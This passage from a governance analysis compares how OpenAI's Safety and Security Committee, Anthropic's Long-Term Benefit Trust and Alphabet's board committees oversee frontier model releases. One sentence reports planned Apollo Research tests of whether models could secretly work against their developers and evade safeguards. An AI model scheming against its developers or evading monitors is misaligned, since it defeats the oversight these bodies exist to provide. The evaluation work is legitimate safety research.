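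The paper assesses 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It rates OpenAI compliant on five, including the committee's power to halt releases, for which it relies on Kolter's testimony. It rates three "potentially noncompliant" and records no outright breach of any of the 20. The largest group, eight commitments, is "presumed compliant", which mostly means that there was no sign of a problem and little evidence either way. This group includes the contract that gives the committee its approval right, which the paper could not confirm was still in force.

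Their most persuasive criticism is that the committee lacks time and staff. Its members are all part-time directors with no known staff of their own. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, so for roughly the committee's first year and a half, the nonprofit had no full-time staff. Unless the committee paid outside advisers, its members had to rely almost entirely on the people they were overseeing. Lopatto and Field reported from the trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI.

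The campaigners had raised this issue before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain's *november update*, from 2025, listed resources for overseeing the company among five indicators to watch over the following year. Calvin told O'Brien at the time that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing how many people work for the committee, without revealing anything about its models.

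Their point about commercial ties applies strongly to the two boards but less to the committee. They list six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having business ties to OpenAI or its market, but only one of the six, Adam D'Angelo, was on the committee. His company, Quora, runs the chatbot service Poe, a major OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, citing material from the Musk lawsuit, adds that he personally held shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. D'Angelo could gain from faster releases and more spending on chips, though nothing public suggests that this has affected his votes. The other directors' ties would matter more if the company defied the committee, because the Foundation's full board would then have to decide how to respond.

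The authors' least well-supported rating concerns the rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety questions. They call the company potentially noncompliant because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack cast doubt on its priorities. But an accident is not evidence that directors were thinking about money, since directors who cared only about the mission could also have failed to hear about a message board. To show a breach, the authors would need minutes, emails or testimony showing why directors made a decision.

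The assessment criticised OpenAI for the near-total overlap of the two boards and for not yet having named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment has since filled that place, but it barely reduced the overlap and did not give the committee any staff.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the assessment directly. Its closest reply came in October, after Bonta's office subpoenaed the company. Pusateri said it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, continued a wider review of its models' activity, notified the organisations affected and published its findings. Those steps address the incident, but not the assessment's questions about the committee.

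The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, renews the doubts about the committee's resources. It also claims that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which dealt with the company's safety framework, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. Kolter had described that team to the court in May as one of OpenAI's safety groups. The only source cited for the dissolution is a careers blog, so the claim needs better support. If it is true, it would be reasonable to ask whether the committee had a say in the decision.

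### The annual mission report

Under its commitments to the attorneys general, OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year to demonstrate its progress towards its mission. Such a report could have answered many of these questions. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026.

This does not necessarily put OpenAI in breach. A full-year report can't realistically be published on the last day of the year, and listed companies normally take some weeks to publish their annual results. The attorneys general may also have privately agreed to a later date. But these explanations become less convincing as the delay grows.

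Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in the report, four of which mainly concern the committee. The campaigners want to know which decisions count as "safety and security", how and when the committee has used its authority, what resources it has, and how it learned of each incident. They also ask whether it reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. A military contract would be a good test of how broadly OpenAI interprets the committee's remit, because the company could present it as an ordinary sale.

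OpenAI may not have to answer any of these questions. Its commitment is to show progress towards the mission, and it could try to do that with chapters on medical research and charitable grants. Public benefit corporations generally have a lot of freedom in their reporting, since the board decides what the company reports about the benefits and harms it causes (Claims Journal, 2026). Every director on the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation also sits on the board of the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it.

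### Judging a committee that works in private

Some of the committee's secrecy is justified. Its papers probably describe ways to misuse a model that OpenAI has not yet blocked, and staff may speak more openly to directors if they expect their words to stay private. Managers may also accept a delay more easily if competitors and customers will not hear of it. None of these reasons applies to basic facts such as the number of reviews and delays. Kolter gave the number of formal requests in open court, and there is no obvious sign that this harmed OpenAI or made the committee's work harder.

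The secrecy also skews the public evidence. If the committee kept a dangerous model off the market in 2025, outsiders would probably never learn of it, whereas the Hugging Face attack became public because the victim disclosed it. Judging the committee mainly by known incidents would therefore be too harsh. But OpenAI can choose which of the committee's successes to mention, and a few favourable examples would not show how often members had failed to intervene.

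A list of dates would therefore be more useful than another general description of the committee's powers. If OpenAI published when the committee first heard of the message board, the decision of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, outsiders could judge whether its reporting system worked without seeing any technical details.

Outside assessments may add a little to what is known. According to ITPro, METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch them. The assessors will have access to source code, training data and OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI expects reports to follow. But the work concerns models and safeguards, so the assessors could find a serious fault without learning whether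 any director knew of it.

Lawsuits may reveal more, as the Musk case did. If California's case goes ahead, Bonta can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its directors available for questioning. He could then find out what the committee knew in May and June 2026. OpenAI would probably try to keep much of that material under seal, and if the parties settled early, the public might never see it.

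## How does Anthropic divide oversight between its board and its trust?

Anthropic lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), choose most of its directors, but the trust cannot stop a model release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's safety framework, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They normally inform the board and the trust afterwards, and need both bodies' approval only when their case depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders have held just over half the votes on most stockholder matters. With the employees' support, they can apparently overrule the trust.

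### The trustees

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and may vote out those who put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic created the trust to protect a majority of its board from that threat. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five members who have no financial stake in the company and can select and remove directors.

Sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust. Trustees serve one-year terms, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. A trustee who wants to stay therefore needs the support of the other trustees, not of Anthropic's managers or investors. Management can still object to a candidate during consultation, and trustees who want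 to stay on good terms with the company may seldom insist on someone its leaders dislike.

The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Cuéllar's background is in law, governance and international affairs, and Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a newsletter's close reading of the listing documents, argues that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety, and these three appointments fit that description. The trust's main job is to judge people, which a former central banker should be able to do, so this weakness is smaller than it sounds. It matters more when the trust has to judge a technical report, as it sometimes does.

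### A majority of seats, but not always of votes

The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and generally carries no vote except to elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original schedule, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones.

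According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it. By loops's count, the trust had then elected four of the board's seven members: Narasimhan, Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not specify who had elected him, so loops worked that out by elimination. Stockholders had elected the other three: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi.

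The trust's directors lost their majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors on each side. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. With the support of his sister and Razavi, he could have overruled the trust's three directors on a risky release. The trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling the seat. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, promises the trust's directors a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats.

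The vacancy supports an older complaint that the trust appoints directors slowly. Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference that uses a language model to check its entries, dates the end of the phase-in to November 2024. A careful search for directors takes time, but if that date is right, the trust took more than a year to use its full power.

### Who can override the trust?

Stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if enough of them agree. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, focused its criticism on this override. The post quotes Anthropic acknowledging the override and a legal account by Morley and colleagues defending it as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The post objected that Anthropic had not published the terms, so outsiders could not tell how hard the override would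 be to use. Requiring 90% of the votes would limit it to emergencies, while requiring 60% would leave the trust dependent on a few large investors.

If Longterm Wiki is right, an older version of the charter set one of the thresholds at 85% of the voting power, but Anthropic has since amended the charter. The version that loops examined in October 2026 contained no override. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, so loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement that might limit the trust's choice of directors was not public either. loops urged Anthropic to publish both agreements and expected that the listing might make them public. The exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus are the natural place to look for the thresholds.

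Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the override is the arrangement's best feature. They compare Anthropic's trust with the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let those directors protect the brand's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by state pension funds, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

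Fried draws the same lesson from Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI in 2023. Guardians whom nobody can remove may go too far, and the people with money and staff will then find a way around them. He expects trustees who face an override to "back off" if investors strongly object to their plans, which he thinks makes the arrangement workable.

The critics worry about the same outcome he predicts. A trust that gives way whenever investors object strongly will not hold back a very profitable model, which is when an independent body would be most useful. The comparison with ice cream is imperfect, because Unilever bore much of the harm from its guardians' decision. If Anthropic's trustees wrongly give way over a dangerous model, much of the harm could fall on people who own no shares. Fried accepts that the arrangement is untested, and three companies are very few to generalise from.

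### What the listing changed

Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic gave its founders special voting rights. The company now has five classes of stock:

- Class A, which public investors buy, has one vote per share.
- Class N, held mainly by strategic business partners, has no votes except where the law requires them.
- Class E goes to employees other than the founders and has votes only on certain limited matters.
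- Class F is a single share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not elect.
- Class T belongs to the trust.

Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can decide most stockholder votes.

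Outside investors probably can no longer override the trust alone. If the override counts votes in the usual way, they hold less than half and could not reach even a simple majority without the founders. But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the listing has shifted power over the trust from outside investors toward the company's own leaders. Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company that the trust's directors oversee, and have two of the seven votes on the founders' share.

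The founders are the people best placed to overrule the trustees, who have no stake in the company. They may well care more about safety than a typical fund manager does, but they also have some of the company's largest stakes. The prospectus lists more than 240 million Class A shares for each founder, including certain stock options, which come to about $20 billion per founder at the offer price of $83.

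Investors can also press their case without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in November 2023. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. A company that will need more money later has a reason to keep shareholders happy now. For now, Anthropic has a cushion, because it expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Some of that money came from suppliers, including about $10 billion from Google and $1 billion from Broadcom.

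The trust should become more important as the founders leave. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard. Stockholders could then replace only about a third of the board's elected seats in a normal year. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's stock to disappear or pass to someone else. Directors would then still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The filing describes these plans as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility", and Anthropic declined to comment further.

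### Who approves, and who only hears about it?

Electing directors is a slow way to influence any single model. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), determines what the board and the trust can do about particular risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a few months after the company rewrote the policy.

The main document for this oversight is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff draft the report, which explains why the company believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and "make the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans to develop or release models. They then "promptly share" their decisions, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the trust. Ordinarily,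 then, both bodies have a right to information but receive it after the decision.

The exception covers what the policy calls marginal risk, the risk Anthropic's models add to a world in which other developers' models are already dangerous. If an argument about marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must give the report their "explicit approval". Requiring approval here is sensible because managers who want to launch may be tempted to argue that their rivals are worse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the approval right as applying when a decision is "partly based" on marginal risk, but the current policy is narrower because it requires a major role. The policy also lets the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the people seeking approval, decide how to interpret it when that takes judgment.

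The trust has more power over outside reviews. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the company must "obtain the approval" of the trust for its choice of reviewers. The board only has to be consulted. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism of the company if they protect confidential information. This may be the most useful right in the policy for trustees without much technical knowledge, because it gives them an expert opinion that management did not write.

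| Matter | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approve it | Receives it afterwards | Receives it afterwards |
| Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Approve it | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| External reviewers | No separate role in the policy | Gives its view | Must approve the choice; can request a review |
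| Reports that staff have broken the policy | The officer can receive them and must address them | Receives quarterly updates, and prompt notice of confirmed breaches with a material safety risk | No stated role |
| Changes to the policy | Propose them | Approves them | Gives its view |

The policy gives the trust no role in handling breaches, which is hard to justify. The company must "regularly brief" the trust on matters related to its Risk Reports, such as training, tests and safeguards, but it need not pass on reports of non-compliance. Trustees deciding whether to keep a director would want to know whether the company had broken its own rules and how the director had responded.

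The trust's approval right is also weakly protected. The board can change the policy "in consultation with" the trust, so it could remove the right over the trustees' objections. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, but they would need to learn of the plan early enough or be willing to reverse it later. It is also unclear whether an outsider could enforce the right. Anthropic deals with California's SB 53 in separate documents, so a breach of this policy might not violate that law.

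### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the October filing were Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither works for Anthropic, and the trust apparently elected both. The committee is the obvious candidate for the independent committee that Dario Amodei promised in the White House Accord. Choosing a committee would be simpler than at OpenAI, because Anthropic has only one board.

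Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he has long experience of presenting safety evidence to regulators who may reject it. Liddell knows government, but neither of them comes from AI research, as two of the five members of OpenAI's committee do. A committee of two also depends on a single person whenever one member is absent or has a conflict of interest.

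The *Responsible Scaling Policy* grants rights only to "the Board" and does not mention this committee, so the committee members' powers depend on what the board has delegated to them.

Management has a firmer place on the nominations and governance committee. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require this committee to be independent. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on the committee. It is odd that a trust set up to keep directors independent is the legal reason an executive can sit there.

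### The disputed launch at Anthropic

Suppose the model with two conflicting test scores belongs to Anthropic and is due to launch in nine days. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, so the launch may fall between two reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving such launches, and the policy does not require the board or the trust to vote. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but directors do not have to approve it.

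The trustees might hear of the dispute at one of their briefings. They could request an external review, but it would cover a Risk Report that may not yet discuss the new model. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but the policy does not require it to wait for them to finish before launching.

The directors are in a much stronger position, because a board can instruct the chief executive to wait even if no policy mentions it. The trustees' best option would be to call the directors they elected. If those directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them with people who would, though probably not within nine days. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive either, so it would have to do that through the directors too.

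### Choosing directors or halting a release

OpenAI's nonprofit has both powers on paper, while Anthropic's trust elects only a majority of directors and cannot halt anything. But the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and company overlap almost completely. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the directors they elect, so a trustee who thinks the board has become careless can say so without admitting that she was careless too.

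The power to halt guards against a particular mistake, such as managers insisting on launching a model that the evidence suggests is unsafe. It works within days and removes no one from their job. It helps much less if the people who hold it have gradually come to think like management, because they will approve the launch too.

The trust's power to choose directors guards against gradual change in the board. Over ten years of pressure from investors and rivals, a board can lose the members who ask awkward questions, and a trust with no shares can keep electing new ones. Fried similarly argues that such arrangements have to work for successors who may be less congenial than the present leaders. But a well-chosen board can still make a bad decision, and Anthropic's trustees may learn of it only afterward.

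Anthropic could cover both failures without changing the trust. Its board could pass a resolution requiring the safety and risk committee's consent before the company sells any model above a certain level of capability or uses it widely internally. The trust would then elect the people with the power to refuse. The board could revoke the resolution as easily as it passed it, but directors who did so would have to explain themselves to the trustees who decide whether they keep their seats.

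## Where do the large listed companies place AI risk on their boards?

The full board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, oversees AI risk and brings in a three-member risk committee "as needed". The committee is independent and can investigate almost anything in the company, but it cannot delay a model. Founders hold most of the votes at both Alphabet and Meta, so they can replace directors who serve on such a committee. Some investors have asked Alphabet for a firmer arrangement, but few other shareholders supported them.

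Alphabet is a useful main example because it builds frontier models, publishes its committee's charter and has faced several shareholder proposals on this subject. The other large listed companies involved are Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

### How Alphabet divides the work

Until October 2025, the Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board dealt with most kinds of risk. Its duties ranged from finance and data privacy to "civil and human rights", as quoted in a shareholder resolution published by ICCR (2023), a coalition of faith-based investors. Alphabet (2024) told shareholders that regular reports from the committee and senior management had kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI.

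The board then created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) sets out the new division of work:

| Body | Main risks it oversees | Its part in AI, according to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Full board (ten directors, seven independent) | Business strategy, product innovation, data privacy and cybersecurity | AI strategy, and ultimate responsibility for AI risk |
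| Audit Committee (three independent directors) | Finance, and the reliability and capacity of infrastructure | The same subjects |
| Risk and Compliance Committee (the same three directors) | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and compliance with the law | Those risks where they relate to AI, "as needed" |
| Compensation Committee (three independent directors) | Pay, leadership and workplace culture | AI talent |

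None of these bodies has responsibility for severe model risk by name. The danger that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, might fall to the full board as a matter of product innovation, or equally to the Risk and Compliance Committee as an operational or reputational risk.

Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter, adopted on 22 October 2025, does not mention AI. It also excludes any risk for which the board or another committee provides "direct oversight". Alphabet's board says it oversees AI risk itself, so a strict reading of the charter could exclude AI from the committee's work. The board evidently reads the charter more loosely, but it has not explained who decides when the committee is needed.

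The board defends the arrangement by saying that AI affects almost everything Alphabet does, from privacy to competition law. It argues that broad categories let the committees adapt as new risks arise, and that regular discussion by all the directors ensures "clear accountability". This is a good argument for having the full board discuss AI strategy, but it is less convincing for the results of safety tests, which somebody has to read closely. If all ten directors are responsible for a 200-page report on a model's dangers, each can reasonably assume that another has studied it. SHARE (2026), a Canadian organisation that represents investors, argues that the lack of a written mandate "diffuses accountability across the Board".

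When Alphabet's whole board oversees AI, the people being overseen take part. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are all directors. When the board argued that it had enough expertise to oversee AI, it gave particular credit to the perspective of "our co-founders and CEO". They probably understand the technology better than most directors, but Pichai cannot provide an independent check on himself.

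### What the risk committee can do

The committee may investigate any matter it thinks necessary, with access to all of Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. It can hire its own advisers at the company's expense without asking management. Managers in charge of risk and compliance may contact the members directly at any time, which could help them report a problem that their boss wants kept quiet.

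Alphabet's committee reviews risks and policies, reports to the board and can recommend appointing executives to oversee risk, but it has little power to act. Its charter lets it approve changes to the company's code of conduct, but not model releases or changes to the safety framework, and it cannot halt anything. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is stronger in this respect, although Alphabet has at least published the charter, so outsiders can see which powers the committee lacks.

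Suppose the model with two conflicting test scores belonged to Google and was due to launch in nine days. The committee has to meet only four times a year, so it might not meet before the launch. A worried risk manager could still call its chair, Roger Ferguson. His committee could question both teams and hire an expert to compare their methods. If the members were still worried, they would have to persuade the full board to tell Pichai to wait. The seven independent directors could outvote Pichai and the founders if they heard about the dispute in time.

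In autumn 2026 Google began offering Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, to trusted cybersecurity partners before releasing it more widely. According to Asianet Newsable, Pichai said it would launch "as soon as we can and as safely as we can". Restricting early access was cautious, but the charter did not require anyone to consult the committee on that decision or on when to end the restriction.

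Directors' time may limit the new committee more than its formal powers do. It has the same three members as the Audit Committee: Marty Chávez, Robin Washington and Ferguson, who chairs both committees. The Audit Committee met 13 times in 2025. With the four meetings that the new charter requires, each member would have at least 17 committee meetings in a similar year. Washington also chairs the Compensation Committee and is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce.

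Alphabet's risk committee had existed for only ten weeks by the end of 2025, so its single meeting that year is no sign of neglect. Alphabet could fairly easily add members with relevant scientific knowledge. The board's chair, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and another director, Frances Arnold, is a professor of bioengineering. Both serve on the governance committee, but any director may attend the risk committee's meetings, so they could already help with technical questions.

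The committee's origins may explain why its charter is mostly about compliance. Hennessy told shareholders that the committee would focus on regulatory and operational risks, and linked the change to the issues raised by generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* connects the rethink to a settlement with investors, and interprets the settlement as a sign that investors wanted to temper "an aggressive competitive culture". A committee designed for that purpose would naturally focus on whether Alphabet obeys the law. It could also examine whether a lawful release is too dangerous, but its charter does not direct it to do so.

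### What founder control changes

Page and Brin held 52.7% of Alphabet's votes in April 2026, mainly through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Founder control is stronger at Meta, at 60.8% of the votes, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. Glass Lewis notes that the founders own less than 20% of the economic value at either company.

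The members of Alphabet's risk committee must meet Nasdaq's independence rules, which concern a director's ties to the company, not who elected her. Alphabet's directors stand for election every year, and shareholders can remove them with or without cause. Page and Brin, voting together, can therefore keep a director whom most other shareholders oppose, or remove one whom they support. The board can also take a member off the committee at any time without removing her as a director.

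This power can matter even if the founders never use it, because a director who wanted to delay a profitable model would know that she needed their support at the next election. Still, outside shareholders seem content with the three present members. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from corporate filings, estimates that each would have won at least 83% of the vote without the Class B shares.

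Founder control is a more direct problem at Meta because Mark Zuckerberg is both founder and chief executive. A Meta committee that wanted to stop a release would be opposing the person with the most power over its members' seats. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019, so a committee there could disagree with Pichai and still have the founders' support. SpaceX would resemble Meta if Musk, who signed the accord for xAI, held a majority of its votes. Anthropic designed its trust to avoid this problem by giving people with no shares the right to choose most directors.

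Founder control could also make a board more cautious. In a company without a controlling shareholder, investors who dislike a costly delay can vote out the directors responsible. At Alphabet, they would need the support of Page or Brin, so the founders could protect a committee that held back a model for six months. But they would protect it only as long as they agreed with it, and a committee is most useful when powerful people disagree with it.

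Founder control also matters because different shareholders bear different losses. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024), a network of investors, published a proposal pointing out that many of Alphabet's shareholders hold shares in a wide range of companies. If a Google model damaged banks or hospitals, these shareholders could lose money on their other investments even if Alphabet's own shares did well, so they have a financial reason to care about some of the harm outside Alphabet. A founder whose wealth is mostly in one company has less of this incentive. Giving founders a majority of votes therefore shifts power away from the shareholders who have the most to lose from damage elsewhere. Even those shareholders, however, have no financial reason to consider harm that never affects their investments.

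### What shareholders asked for

Investors have been asking Alphabet to clarify its oversight for several years. A 2023 resolution criticised the old audit committee's handling of risk and won 8.40% of the vote. A 2024 proposal asked the board to add AI to that committee's charter. Its supporters said they could not tell how directors resolved conflicts between the company's AI principles and its financial goals.

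SHARE filed a similar proposal in 2026 on behalf of the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. It asked Alphabet to give the Audit Committee formal oversight of "responsible development and deployment" of AI and of risks to human rights. The committee would have discussed with the full board significant AI policies, regulatory risks and the company's compliance with its own rules. The investors complained that the October 2025 changes had removed civil and human rights from the committees' written duties.

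Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, repeating that the whole board was responsible and that existing committees were enough. It also pointed to the company's annual AI report and the technical reports it publishes on its models. Outsiders can learn from these reports how a model performed in tests, but not which directors examined the results or what they asked.

At the annual meeting in June, the proposal received 3.73% of the vote. Alphabet does not publish results by class of share, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the result without Class B shares by assuming that their holders all voted with the board and subtracting their votes from the total.

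| Shareholder proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.10% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.50% | 4.6% |

This method gives the highest possible outside support for a shareholder proposal, because the true figure would be lower if any Class B holders voted for it or did not vote. The founders decided the vote on equal voting rights. The AI oversight proposal would have failed even without their shares, because nearly nine in ten of the remaining votes were against it or abstentions.

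This does not mean investors think Alphabet's oversight is good. Glass Lewis suggests that they hesitate to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. It adds that some may have worried about adding to the audit committee's already heavy workload. Naming that committee was also odd once Alphabet had one specifically for risk. The proposal was mainly about human rights, so one that gave the newer committee a say over dangerous models would have better tested investors' views on severe risk.

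The proposal is unlikely to have prompted Alphabet's board to create the Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, because it criticises the committee's charter, and so at least its final text must have come afterward. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* nevertheless credits the proposal with moving the company before the vote, on the grounds that the board created the committee and later cited it in its reply to the proposal. Earlier investor complaints and the settlement may have played some part.

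Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. But proposals that investors refiled in 2026 won about as much support as before. Support for the one on AI data slipped from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and rose from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. Support for a proposal about Amazon's data centres and its climate targets fell only from 20.1% to 18.4%. The 2026 drop in the average was therefore probably due more to less popular new proposals than to investors losing interest in AI.

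One of the least popular shareholder proposals asked Amazon to create an AI advisory council focused on workers, and it won 0.001% of the vote. The council would have had a different purpose from a board committee on model risk, so the result is weak evidence of whether Amazon's shareholders would support such a committee.

Shareholders may also find it harder to get a vote at all, and a board does not have to explain in public its position on a proposal it keeps off the ballot. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals, and officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed on only five. The commission stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 season. Amazon then sought to exclude seven proposals, none of which reached a vote. Alphabet gave notice of one exclusion in 2026, and Meta gave none.

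### Committees at companies that mostly use AI

The investors behind Alphabet's 2026 proposal said companies were increasingly assigning AI to a board committee. They named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had given at least one committee oversight of AI, responsible AI or AI-related risks. These examples support their argument that a written mandate is practical, but they are weaker evidence about oversight of frontier models because the four companies face very different risks.

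An online marketplace such as eBay might use AI to detect fraud or answer customers. Its directors need to know whether the system leaks personal data, discriminates against sellers or gives false information. A privacy or audit committee can handle much of this with help from lawyers and security staff, and the company can usually switch off a faulty tool or change supplier. A company training a frontier model has to ask what strangers could do with the model and whether it might break into other people's systems during a test. Microsoft faces both kinds of risk.

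Counting the boards with an AI committee would reveal little about how well directors oversee the most dangerous models. Most large companies buy or adapt AI, and a committee that reviews a chatbot supplier's contract would count the same as one that reviews tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. A more useful count would cover only frontier developers and record whether the committee's charter names severe model risk, who must report to the committee, and whether it can delay a release.

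Shareholder proposals outside the technology industry cover a wide range of AI issues. In 2025, Berkshire Hathaway, an investment and insurance group, faced a proposal to create a board committee on AI. In 2026, Walmart's shareholders voted on a proposal about the effects of AI and automation on its workforce, and a proposal at the Southern Company, an electricity supplier, concerned the cost of data centres. Each issue could deserve a board's attention even if it is unrelated to the dangers of building a frontier model.

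### Choosing a committee for the accord

Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord, which committed them to an independent board committee. The White House's statement of 3 December, as CNA quotes it, does not name the committee any of them will use. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but both have oversight duties under the EU code.

Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee is the obvious candidate to take on the accord's work. Its members are independent, and its charter allows the board or the committee itself to add new subjects, so the board could assign the work without rewriting the charter. Rewriting it would still be wise, because the charter excludes risks that the board oversees directly, which would leave room for dispute about who was in charge. A clear mandate would also bring Google closer to the EU code's standard arrangement.

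To meet the accord's duty to get problems fixed, the committee would also need the power to require repairs or hold back a model, which its charter does not give it. Page and Brin have enough votes to replace the board if it refused to grant that power or granted it against their wishes.

Nvidia's choice is different because it is mainly a chip maker. A committee there could examine the company's own models closely and still not see the far larger number that other developers train on its chips. At SpaceX, the committee would have to make time for AI alongside the company's rocket business.

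The committees' oversight will also depend on who writes the reports they receive. After the signing, Musk said the companies had agreed to "grading each other's homework". A direct competitor would hardly count as the independent auditor that the accord requires. If rivals assessed one another, they would bring rare technical knowledge, but a committee would have to consider whether a harsh report reflected a real danger or an interest in slowing a competitor. A lenient report might be no easier to trust, since the company under review could soon be assessing its reviewer.

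## How does a safety finding reach the board?

A worrying test result normally passes through testers, a group of safety managers and senior executives before any director sees it. Each of them may have good reasons to soften the result or hold it back, and the executives usually want to release the model. A few routes bypass these people. Internal auditors can report directly to a board committee, outside assessors can publish what they find, and California requires the largest developers to pass employees' safety reports to directors every quarter.

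### From the test to the directors

Suppose that, three weeks before a launch, an evaluator at OpenAI finds signs that a new model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. That would put the model in the highest of three tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules.

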